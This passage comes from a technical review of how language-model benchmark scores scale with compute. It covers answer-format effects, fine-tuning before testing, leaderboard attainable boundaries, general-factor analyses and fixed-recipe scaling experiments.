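where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. If fine-tuned GSM8K scores had a mean of 45% and a standard deviation of 20 points, an R² of 0.763 would turn into 0.96, almost exactly the published figure. If this is the reason, the values from the main fits can't be compared with R² from other studies, and the straight-line values are the safer guide. MMLU has the higher R² of the two in every pair of fits, whichever method the researchers used.

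### Cloze format against multiple-choice format

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, used cloze format for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag and multiple-choice format for MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues followed the same procedures, then switched the formats, changing how the questions were presented and scored but not the questions or models themselves.

| Benchmark | Gap in cloze format | Gap in multiple-choice format | Multiple choice after fine-tuning |
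|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | about 7 points | 0.5 points |

Newer models have no significant advantage on any of the three in cloze format. If they had memorised the questions, they should have done better in both formats. They are better at reading a list of lettered options and giving the right letter. Small models are especially bad at this and tend to answer A whatever the question.

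The fine-tuning data support the same explanation. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out that MMLU's training questions are largely reading comprehension, whereas its test questions cover general knowledge. Fine-tuning on the training questions could have taught the models little of the law or medicine in MMLU, yet it closed the gap.

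Most of the gap between newer and older models on MMLU reflects skill at the multiple-choice format, where the gap is 7 points. The gap would shrink somewhat in cloze format anyway, because cloze scores only reach about 50%, compared with about 70% for multiple choice. If it shrank in proportion to the range of scores above the floor, it would be about 4 points. The observed cloze gap is 0.8 points, so the format accounts for roughly four fifths of the newer models' advantage.

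Among the older models alone, the unexplained variance fell from 37% to 5% after they were trained on 64,000 multiple-choice questions. Skill at the format can account for only part of this 32-point fall, because some of it comes from the straighter curve.

The format also determines where the curve starts to rise. In cloze format, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag scores improve smoothly, even for small models. In multiple-choice format, they stay near chance until about 10²² to 10²³ FLOPs and then climb steeply, as MMLU scores do. The sudden rise remains when accuracy is replaced with the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probability the model assigns to each option. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore recommend cloze format for predicting large models' scores from small ones.

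They report no R² for ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag in either format. The smooth rise and the lack of an age gap are consistent with a close fit in cloze format but don't establish one, because models of the same age could still scatter widely around the curve even when the two averages agree.

Stronger models score lower in cloze format than in multiple-choice format. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports scores for several models in both formats, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. With ten examples, one model scored 80% on ARC-Challenge in multiple-choice format and 50% in cloze format. The number of examples can matter just as much. Some models scored 25% on multiple-choice HellaSwag with no examples, which is no better than guessing, and between 38% and 75% with one. A pooled fit that mixes formats or numbers of examples will therefore contain scatter unrelated to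 how the models were made.

### The harder benchmarks

Hugging Face replaced its benchmarks in June 2024, partly because some newer models seemed to have been trained on the old questions or on very similar data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their comparison on five of the six replacements, leaving out IFEval because base models are not trained to follow instructions. They reused their earlier fine-tuned models and added no training data for the new benchmarks. They tested the maths-tuned versions on MATH Level 5 and the multiple-choice-tuned versions on the other four.

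| Benchmark | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap as a share of the range from worst to best model | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 points | 13.7% | 2.4 points |
| GPQA | 1.4 points | 14.5% | 0.2 points |
| MuSR | 1.5 points | 12.1% | 0.0 points |
| BBH | 2.5 points | 9.7% | 1.5 points |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 points | 10.0% | 1.3 points |

Newer models did significantly better on all five benchmarks before fine-tuning. The gaps are small in points because even the best of these models score low. As a share of the range of scores, most of the gaps are nearly as large as MMLU's 15.3%, though all are well below GSM8K's 25.0%.

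Leaked test questions are an unlikely cause of the gaps on GPQA and MuSR. Hugging Face considered both benchmarks uncontaminated because access to GPQA's questions is restricted and MuSR was new. Even so, practice on multiple-choice questions removed both gaps. MuSR relies on chained reasoning, so this kind of scatter is not limited to tests of recall.

The gap remained statistically significant on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5. On MMLU-Pro, this was partly because the fine-tuning questions mostly had four options, so the models had little practice with the letters after D. When the researchers cut each MMLU-Pro question to four options, tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 to 1.6 points, and the remainder was not significant. For MATH Level 5, they suspect the notation, since its problems contain many more typeset equations than the tuning data, but they did not test this.

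These results don't include R² for any of the five benchmarks. On GPQA and MuSR, it would probably be low regardless of preparation. The gaps and percentages in the table imply that only about 10 points separate the worst model from the best on GPQA, and about 12 on MuSR, while the standard error of a single score is about 2 points on both. BBH and MMLU-Pro have ranges of about 26 points and many more questions, so fits on those would be more informative.

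### Whether fine-tuning hides real differences

Equal scores after equal tuning could mean that the models were equally able all along, that the tuning hid real differences, or that it damaged the newer models. The evidence against a real difference is stronger on MMLU than on GSM8K. In their appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate how much of the newer models' advantage does not come from training on the test task. The estimate is −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2), so a real advantage of up to about 6 points on GSM8K would be compatible with the data.

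Some evidence suggests that tuning could harm newer models in particular. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving with more text, but after instruction tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. In much smaller models, parameter changes of the same size did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted, even when the changes were random noise.

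Newer models in the main sample were often pretrained on a very large number of tokens, up to 15 trillion for Llama 3 8B. Several of them, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, got worse when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first fine-tuned them, so the team used a learning rate ten times lower, which changes the parameters less at each step. They also tried five learning rates on the MMLU data and gave only the newer models the best one for each. The gap moved from −0.5 to +0.5 points, so the choice of learning rate did not handicap the newer models much on MMLU. They did not run this check on GSM8K. Springer and colleagues found no decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so the problem may be rarer in larger models.

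Comparing models at equal compute can also hide an improvement. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B used similar compute and score about the same. But Llama 3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter and Llama 2 70B on about 29, much closer to the ratio of roughly 20 that makes the best use of compute. With equally good data and architecture, Llama 3 8B should have scored lower. A model that matches the older trend despite an inefficient split between size and data is probably better in other respects, such as data quality or architecture.

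*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), a larger study from the same research group, tested whether fine-tuning merely imposes its own order on the models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt fine-tuned 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters separately on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks. Before fine-tuning, two benchmarks ranked two models in the same order about 76% of the time, on average. Afterwards the figure was about 88%, and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

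They also measured how well each model predicted Wikipedia articles, forum posts and scientific papers from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. For base models, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning on about 89% of model pairs. This suggests that fine-tuning did not overwrite what the models learned in pretraining. The agreement was only about 76% for instruction-tuned models, whose post-training makes them worse at predicting ordinary text.

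After fine-tuning, a single dimension, the general factor, accounted for 86% of the variation in scores across benchmarks, up from 70%. Among Qwen models alone, its share rose from 74% to 93%. Models with more pretraining compute scored higher on this factor. These figures may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Zhang and colleagues excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

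The results show that fine-tuning preserves the differences in general ability that pretraining produces. A model with extra practice in mathematics may have a real advantage that predicting ordinary text doesn't measure. Skill with lettered options is a nuisance on MMLU, which is meant to measure knowledge, but practice in chaining arithmetic steps improves the ability that GSM8K is meant to measure. Fine-tuning every model on 600,000 maths problems shows that older models could have caught up with little extra training, but the newer ones were still better at such problems before the tuning.

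The choice of tuning data is another weakness. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. A different but equally reasonable choice of tuning data could therefore change the adjusted scores in a pooled fit considerably.

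Wang and Heckel replaced the tuning dataset with reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer. It then answers each remaining question many times and gets a reward when an answer matches its most common answer to that question, so the method needs no further correct answers. On MATH500, changing the first question moved the final score by less than 1 point. Models tuned on half the test scored almost as well on the other half, which suggests that they had not simply memorised answers.

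They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions' published scores averaged 27 points above the base model's, and almost none of that advantage remained after the treatment. Because all the versions share one base model, the 27 points would appear entirely as scatter in a pooled plot. Some of the difference may arise because different teams produced the published scores. The treatment may improve reasoning as well as familiarity with the task.

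One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which its developers had trained on the written reasoning of a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead. Equal preparation removed most of the scatter between these models, but the remaining difference is hard to attribute to format.

Preparation during pretraining can improve general ability as well as performance on one test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports on more than 500 models trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs. The researchers selected web pages that resembled the training questions of ten benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. The paper found that models trained on these pages performed as well as models trained with 2.1 times the compute on DCLM-Baseline, a strong filtered dataset, or 4.7 times the compute on unfiltered web text. Those factors correspond to a scatter of 0.32 and 0.67 orders of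 magnitude in compute between models that differ only in their choice of web pages.

When the researchers selected pages to match 39 other benchmarks instead, the models still equalled or beat the DCLM-Baseline models on the original ten, so some of the benefit carries over to tests that the data selection did not target. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that DCLM-Baseline also involves some preparation, because its developers used a popular post-training dataset as a model of good text when they filtered the web. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that much of what developers call data quality is similarity to the test task.

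Developers have little incentive to make their preparation equal. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game between developers who choose how much to train for the test. It proves that current benchmarks lead to games with no Nash equilibrium, so whatever the developers choose, at least one could gain by changing its choice alone. Tuning every model before testing gives exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and the ranking then follows the models' underlying quality. Outside evaluators can do this only with models whose developers allow fine-tuning, which excludes many of the strongest commercial ones.

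## What thousands of post-trained models show

Benchmark scores follow training compute more closely when models are prepared the same way, but nobody has done this for the thousands of models on public leaderboards. Most of these are versions of a few dozen base models that many developers have post-trained with their own recipes.

An early attempt to find order in such a mixture dates from 2024, when Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed about 100 public models. They used principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated scores with a few combinations that preserve most of the differences between models, and they interpreted these combinations as underlying capabilities. Within a model family, capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute:

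capability = a + b × log₁₀(training compute)

Each family has its own a and b, so capability grows with compute at different rates in different families. A logistic curve shared by all families then converts capability into a score on each benchmark.

If one model family needs three times as much compute as another to reach the same capability, its models lie about half an order of magnitude further to the right on a pooled plot for every benchmark that depends on that capability. Differences in efficiency therefore scatter models in the same direction across these benchmarks, so a model above the curve on one will usually be above it on others.

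In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar structure in a much larger collection of models. Three components accounted for about 95% of the variance in scores on six benchmarks. The best models' values on the first component rose clearly with compute, but their values on the other two stayed almost flat. Scores on a benchmark that depends heavily on those two components would scatter widely at any level of compute.

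### The best scores at each level of compute

Zhang and colleagues combined existing leaderboard results for about 5,000 models with their own tests of about 2,400 more, released between April 2024 and March 2026. Their main analysis uses the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran until March 2025 and scored models on IFEval, BBH, MATH Level 5, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro.

Each model's compute figure is the pretraining compute of its base model, so all versions of one base model form a vertical column on the plot. Llama 3 8B has 633 versions in the leaderboard data, all at about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs, and Mistral 7B has 288. Score differences within a column come from post-training and noise.

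The researchers therefore fitted a curve near the top of the columns instead of through the middle. This curve, the attainable boundary, marks the score that only about 2% of models at a given compute exceed. They gave it the usual logistic shape and required that it never fall as compute rises.

The fitting procedure sets the curve's height by penalizing each model's distance from it, at 0.98 per point for models above the curve and 0.02 per point for models below. Raising the curve a little reduces the penalty for every model above it and increases the penalty for every model below. The two effects cancel when the models below outnumber those above by 49 to 1, which leaves 2% of models above the curve.

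A curve through the single best model at each compute level would be much less reliable. One version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best versions of the same base model reached 36% and 8%. The highest score also tends to rise with the number of versions people submit, even if none uses a better method.

The table gives the attainable scores at 10²⁴ FLOPs, enough to train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 12 trillion tokens. The last column corrects for guessing.

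| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOPs | Share of the way from the floor to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.8% | about 83% |
| BBH | 70.0% | about 58% |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | about 51% |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% | about 54% |
| MuSR | 53.5% | about 28% |
| GPQA | 42.4% | about 23% |

MATH Level 5 and MuSR have almost the same attainable score, but MuSR has a much higher floor. These figures come from a single fit that ignores release dates, and release dates matter a great deal for MATH.

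Testing many of the versions adds little information. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same boundaries with about 20% of the testing budget by choosing models spread across the compute range, and 5% was enough for GPQA and MuSR.

### Which boundaries moved

To test whether the boundaries hold over time, the researchers divided the leaderboard into four periods, one ending in June 2024 and one for each of the next three quarters. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and counted how many models in the next period stayed below it, using only the compute levels that both periods covered.

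On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is loose, because it allows anywhere from none to 4% of the new models to exceed the boundary. Successive periods also share many base models. Versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B appear in all four periods, so the test partly measures whether developers found better ways to post-train the same base models within a few months.

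The extra 2,400 models provide a harder test because some appeared a year after the leaderboard closed and were built on new base models. The old boundaries still lay above almost all the best new scores, except on MATH Level 5. Two of the four stable benchmarks, BBH and MuSR, mostly test multi-step reasoning, so stable boundaries are not limited to tests of knowledge.

On MATH Level 5, more models than intended scored above the boundary from the previous period, especially in the earliest comparison. The same pattern was weaker on IFEval. Among the newly tested models, the MATH boundary rose mostly at high compute, with little sign of improvement at low compute.

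The leaderboard's first version, which included MMLU and GSM8K, gave quite different results. Attainable scores on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, jumped between the first two periods. By the third period, scores had stopped improving over time on all six benchmarks, and they still rose clearly with compute only on MMLU. Most of these older benchmarks could no longer distinguish the best large models from the best small ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the questions were too old or had leaked into training data.

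The researchers also fitted boundaries to a smaller collection from Epoch AI that includes closed commercial models. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME, an American school competition, did not. A developer's MATH score would therefore depend on choices other than its compute budget.

### The rise of small models on MATH

Zhang and colleagues fitted another boundary to MATH Level 5 and MMLU-Pro, using parameter count and release date instead of compute. They expressed scores in logits, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 50% is 0 logits, and 94% is about 2.75. The formula includes a smooth trend over time and lets the effect of model size differ between early and late models.

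| Quantity | MATH Level 5 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model, earliest | 3% | 15% |
| Attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model, latest | 94% | 52% |
| Size effect in logits, early | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Size effect in logits, late | 0.76 | 0.47 |

At 13 billion parameters, the attainable MATH score rose from near zero to near the maximum, while the attainable MMLU-Pro score rose from just above its 11% floor to about 50%. The researchers conclude that knowledge-heavy benchmarks remain limited by scale, because larger models keep a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro that they have mostly lost on MATH. It was also more common on MATH than on MMLU-Pro for larger models to fail to beat the best score small models had already achieved.

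But the late size effect in logits is larger on MATH. Converting logits back into points reconciles the two findings. On a logistic curve, the slope in points is the size effect multiplied by q × (1 − q), where q is the score as a fraction. The slope is 4.3 points per unit of log parameters on MATH, where the score is 94%, and 11.7 points on MMLU-Pro, where the score is 52%. If both scores were 50%, the same size effects would give slopes of 19 points for MATH and 12 for MMLU-Pro. Larger models have lost most of their advantage on MATH because small models are near the ceiling, and the size effects are not evidence that mathematics depends less on size.

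Training compute also varies among models with 13 billion parameters. Training a model of that size takes about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs on 2 trillion tokens, the amount used for Llama 2, and 1.2 × 10²⁴, or 7.5 times as much, on the 15 trillion used for Llama 3. Part of the rise on both benchmarks therefore comes from additional pretraining, which this fit can't separate from better recipes.

Leaked questions could have raised the MATH scores too. Zhang and colleagues looked for leakage in a related test, the 2025 AIME, by predicting 90 models' scores on it from their scores on MATH-500. Models released after the AIME questions became public did slightly better than predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This is some evidence against leakage in the AIME but very little against leakage in MATH, whose problems were public before any of the 90 models came out.

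### Scatter below the boundary

A boundary describes the best models, so it can be stable and rise smoothly with compute even on a benchmark where most models scatter widely. In an invented example, scores on two benchmarks follow a bell curve at a given level of compute. Models average 50% on one, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and 36% on the other, with a standard deviation of 10. The boundary, set at the 0.98 quantile, lies 2.05 standard deviations above the average, which is 56.2% on the first benchmark and 56.5% on the second, so the boundaries alone would make the benchmarks look nearly identical.

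Sampling error also raises a boundary. On MuSR, the part of this error specific to each model is about 1.3 points at a score of 50%, so even if all models at some level of compute had the same ability, the boundary would lie almost 3 points above their true score.

The fitting loss is a rough measure of the scatter. Averaged over the six benchmarks and three fitting periods, the loss per model was 0.0041 on a scale where a perfect score is 1. Since a model below the boundary incurs a loss of 0.02 per unit of distance, models were on average at most about 20 points below it. A flat boundary that ignores compute had a loss of 0.0054, so including compute reduced the loss by 24%. On models from the following period, the reduction was 21%. Knowing the compute of a post-trained model's base therefore leaves most of its distance from the top unexplained, although these percentages are not R² values.

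Post-training contributes more to this scatter on some benchmarks than on others. Zhang and colleagues found that official base models were already close to the boundary for post-trained models on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Post-training raised scores much more on MATH and IFEval than on MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA and MuSR. Scores in a sample that mixes lightly and heavily post-trained models will therefore scatter more on MATH and IFEval.

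Unlike that result, the results for base models alone do not favour the view that knowledge follows compute better than reasoning does. The researchers counted how often a base model with more compute scored lower than one with less. The rate in their chart is about 0.33 on the knowledge-heavy MMLU-Pro and 0.30 on the mathematical MATH Level 5, where random order would give 0.5. Compute was therefore about as poor a guide to the order of base models on one test as on the other.

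These rates can be converted into a rough scatter in compute terms. If residuals follow a bell curve and two models differ by Δ orders of magnitude in compute, the chance that the larger one scores lower is

P(wrong order) = Φ(−Δ / (1.41 × d))

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve and d is the typical residual divided by the slope. The MMLU-Pro rate of 0.33 gives d = 1.6 × Δ, and the MATH rate of 0.30 gives d = 1.35 × Δ. If the models in each comparison differed by a factor of two in compute, the scatter d would be about 0.5 orders of magnitude on MMLU-Pro and 0.4 on MATH.

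The difference between 0.33 and 0.30 is too small to favour MATH, because there are only a few dozen official base models. Both rates also have causes unrelated to knowledge or reasoning. Weak base models score near zero on MATH, so their order there is due to chance, and some score poorly on MMLU-Pro because their training included few questions with lettered options.

The best score among post-trained models falls much less often as compute rises than the base-model score does. Some of that regularity is expected, because the best of several hundred versions varies less than the score of one base model. But results on MuSR suggest that post-training also reveals differences that don't appear in base-model scores. The best post-trained versions improved clearly with size on that benchmark, even though larger base models had no clear advantage over smaller ones.

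### A general factor and what remains

Scores on all six benchmarks could rise with model size because of one shared ability, separate skills or both. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tried to separate these explanations using 4,281 models from the same leaderboard. They had each model's answer to each question, about 88 million in all, and measured model size in parameters rather than training compute.

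Fitting every question at once would have been impractical, so the researchers drew 400 random samples of questions from the six benchmarks. On each sample, they compared six structures, including one in which each benchmark measures an unrelated ability and one in which a single ability accounts for everything. They preferred a structure with a general factor that affects all the questions and a specific factor for each benchmark that affects only that benchmark's questions. When tested on answers held back from the fit, this structure predicted them better than or about as well as the alternatives did. A more flexible structure matched the correlations between questions more closely but predicted the held-back answers much worse.

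In the chosen structure, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u × g + v × s − difficulty)))

The model's general factor is g, and its specific factor for that benchmark is s. The weights u and v measure how strongly the question depends on g and s respectively. The specific factors are uncorrelated with g by definition, so they describe how much better or worse a model does on one benchmark than expected from g.

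The researchers then regressed g and each specific factor on the logarithm of parameter count, labels for the kind of post-training, and a term for each group of contributors. The contributor term accounts for what models from the same source have in common.

The table shows how much each factor rises, on its own standardised scale, when parameter count increases tenfold. Reliability close to 1 means the slope hardly changed from one sample of questions to the next.

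| Factor | Rise per tenfold increase in parameters | Reliability of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BBH | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 |

Larger models do better on BBH because their general factor is higher. The near-zero slope means that if two models have the same general factor and one is ten times larger, the larger one has no expected advantage on BBH, though it does have one on MMLU-Pro.

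Hardy and colleagues take this as evidence that gains on knowledge-heavy benchmarks depend strongly on scale, while scale adds little to complex reasoning beyond general ability. The MMLU-Pro result supports the claim about knowledge, although a reliability of 0.57 means that the slope varied considerably with the choice of questions. GPQA fits that claim less well, because it demands specialist knowledge but its specific factor barely rises with size. The MMLU-Pro factor could also partly reflect skill at handling that test's long lists of options.

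For IFEval, post-training matters far more than size. Models with a chat template, a standard conversation format that usually accompanies instruction tuning, were 1.82 units higher on the IFEval factor than models without one, with a reliability of 0.99. They were 1.03 units lower on the MuSR factor, though that estimate was much less reliable (0.47). One of two models of the same size can therefore score higher on IFEval but lower on MuSR, which adds scatter to both benchmarks.

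### Why the raw slopes vary more

Hardy and colleagues also split the variance in the leaderboard's ordinary scores among the benchmark, the contributor, the model's architecture, its type of post-training and combinations of these. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variance, the contributor for about 9%, architecture for 4% and type of post-training for 2%. Contributors differ in their data, tuning methods and compute, so the contributor term captures parts of the training recipe that the labels for architecture and post-training miss.

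They next let the slope against log parameters vary with each of these features and calculated

reliability = (average slope)² / ((average slope)² + variance of the slopes)

The result was 0.53, far below the 0.97 for the general factor. It implies that the standard deviation of the slopes is about 94% of their average. Scores would barely rise with size for some combinations of benchmark, contributor and architecture, and would rise about twice as fast as average for others.

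The contrast between a reliability of 0.53 for the raw slope and 0.97 for the general factor exaggerates the benefit of using the general factor. Differences between benchmarks, alone or combined with other features, account for just over half of the variation in raw slopes, and a single general factor has no such differences by construction. Removing them from the formula raises the reliability of the raw slope to about 0.70. The researchers also note that the two measures are not interchangeable, because the raw figure concerns variation between kinds of model and benchmark, while the figure for the general factor comes from repeated samples of questions.

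### What the controls leave in

The regression can remove average differences between types of post-training and between groups of contributors if the leaderboard labels are right, but Hardy and colleagues caution that the quality of these labels is unknown. The regression has no term for the base model's training data, number of training tokens or release date. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B are almost the same size, but Llama 3 8B had nearly nine times the training compute. The size term is nearly the same for both, so most of the difference between them remains as unexplained variation or shifts the other estimates.

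A slope against parameters therefore can't be read as a slope against compute. Ten times the parameters means ten times the compute if the larger models in a sample trained on the same number of tokens as the smaller ones, but a hundred times if tokens increased in proportion to parameters. The extra size effect on MMLU-Pro could reflect a benefit of more parameters that spending the same compute on more text would not provide.

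The general factor also depends on the method. Structures of this kind tend to exaggerate it in data on human test-takers, and nobody has established whether they do the same for language models. The more flexible structures still fitted well when the researchers shuffled which questions belonged to which benchmark. Some questions also remained correlated after the analysis accounted for the general and specific factors, which suggests that models share tendencies that cut across benchmarks, perhaps in how they handle a format.

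Ranking the models by the general factor mostly preserved the leaderboard's order, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. An attainable boundary depends mainly on models near the top, where targeted tuning and luck have the most influence, so it can rise without a matching rise in general ability.

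## How much scatter remains when the recipe is held fixed

Leaderboard models differ in compute, but differences in their data, architecture and post-training also add to the scatter. A team training its own series of models can vary compute and hold the rest of the recipe fixed. Scores then deviate from the fitted curve only because of randomness in training or testing, or because the curve has the wrong shape. Comparing these small deviations with the scatter among leaderboard models gives a rough estimate of how much of that scatter comes from differences in recipe.

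### One recipe at many sizes

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple ran 130 training experiments with one architecture and one set of rules for choosing the training settings. Their main data mixture was 75% filtered web text, 15% computer code and 10% mathematics problems with solutions. For the main fit, they used only models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

With Q for the score after correction for guessing, the curve they fitted to each benchmark is

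−log(Q) = A / C^α

Taking logarithms again gives log(−log(Q)) = log(A) − α × log(C), which is a straight line that ordinary least squares can fit. On GSM8K, α is about 0.37, so ten times the compute divides −log(Q) by 2.4. That takes the score from 16% at 10²¹ FLOPs to 46% at 10²². On TriviaQA, α is about 0.21 and the same increase in compute takes the score from 22% to 39%. (The published coefficients reproduce the observed scores only if the column labelled A is read as e^(−α) and the column labelled α as log A. The figures here use that reading.)

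Within the fitted range, the curve had an average R² of 0.986 and a typical residual of 1.1 points. The prediction errors published beside these figures match the averages for ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag, so the R² almost certainly covers only those five benchmarks. The models span about 3.3 orders of magnitude of compute, so an R² of 0.986 corresponds to a scatter of roughly 0.11 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.3.

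For the other benchmarks, the best evidence is how well the curve predicted the scores of larger models. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, leaving out any that scored within 5 points of guessing. They then used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The table includes HumanEval, which has 164 short programming tasks and checks answers by running the code.

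| Benchmark | Average error, points | Error relative to the score | Slope at 2 × 10²² FLOPs | Error in orders of magnitude of compute | Average error with a fitted ceiling, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.3% | 12 | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 2.4% | 8 | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 3.7% | 10 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| HumanEval | 1.7 | 5.1% | 15 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 6.2% | 17 | 0.15 | 2.9 |
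| GSM8K | 5.6 | 9.7% | 28 | 0.20 | 6.4 |

GSM8K has the largest error, both in points and relative to the score. But its scores rise so steeply with compute that the 5.6-point error corresponds to only 0.20 orders of magnitude of compute, a factor of 1.6. HellaSwag's error is smaller in points but corresponds to a factor of 2 in compute.

These errors are upper limits on the scatter because they also include any error from using the wrong curve shape. Most of HellaSwag's error comes from the curve shape. The original curve rises towards 100%, but when Krajewski and colleagues estimated the ceiling from the data, they got 91%, and the error fell from 3.0 to 0.8 points. Adding a ceiling did not help on GSM8K, and a more flexible curve with a bend raised the error to 8.1 points. The finite number of GSM8K questions explains little of the error, since it produces a standard error of only about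 1.5 points.

A longer extrapolation gives a different ranking. Heineman and colleagues used models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer to predict the performance of a 13-billion-parameter model trained with roughly 200 times as much compute as the largest of them. The relative error was 1.4% on HellaSwag, 2.5% on TriviaQA, 4.3% on MMLU, 9.2% on HumanEval, 9.7% on ARC-Challenge and 38.6% on GSM8K. ARC-Challenge was the most predictable of the six benchmarks in the Apple table but has the second-largest error here. GSM8K has the largest relative error in both studies.

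Splitting compute differently between size and data adds some error too. When Krajewski and colleagues included models with up to 160 tokens per parameter, they gave parameters and tokens separate terms:

−log(Q) = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The average error was 0.9 points on the models in the fit and 1.8 points on held-out models, which were either larger or trained at the highest ratio. Models that split compute very differently between parameters and tokens therefore still follow a predictable pattern, but part of that pattern would look like scatter in a plot against compute alone.

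Changing the data had a far greater effect on some benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues trained a second series on C4, an older collection of web text, with everything else unchanged. Eight benchmarks still rose well above chance and followed the same kind of curve, but scores on mathematics and code stayed near zero. At 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, GSM8K is at 39% on the curve for the main mixture, so data alone can change a GSM8K score by nearly 40 points at equal compute.

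### Arithmetic under other recipes

Other series also show how much GSM8K depends on the recipe. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested Delphi, a series of open models trained at twelve compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Every budget except the largest has three models that differ only in their random seed. GSM8K scores stay at the floor until about 10²² FLOPs and reach 25.9% at 10²³. Apple's curve reaches the same score at about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, 44 times less compute.

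The gap between the two recipes is 1.6 orders of magnitude, compared with an error of 0.2 within Apple's recipe. The mathematics problems in Apple's training data probably account for much of the gap. Prompts and sampling methods can also change GSM8K scores, so the gap may not come entirely from training.

Even with a fixed recipe, an ordinary curve fitted to Delphi models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs predicted a score 12 points too low for the largest model. This could be because arithmetic ability appears erratically, or because scores near zero contain too little information to fit a curve. To find out, van Adrichem and colleagues made the problems easier by adding hints, such as a worked solution with some of the words masked. With half the words visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scored above 7%, and scores rose smoothly with compute.

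They then fitted one curve to compute and hints together. Above the floor it has the form

score = L + (ceiling − L) / (1 + exp(−(β₁x + β₂H + β₃)))

where x is log₁₀ of compute, H is the amount of help and L is the lower limit. Setting H to zero gives a prediction for the original benchmark. For the most accurate forecast, the help came from a stronger model that could see the solution and influenced each word the tested model wrote. Using only models with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the target's compute, this curve came within 3 points of the 25.9%. There is only one model at 10²³ FLOPs, so some luck may be involved. Still, the small models evidently did improve steadily, and GSM8K's all-or-nothing scoring hid it.

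Repeated attempts can also lift scores off the floor. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested Pythia models on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH. The Pythia family has up to 12 billion parameters per model and a single training corpus. By including versions saved during training, the researchers covered about five orders of magnitude of compute. They measured the pass rate, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and fitted

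−log(pass rate) = E + B / C^α

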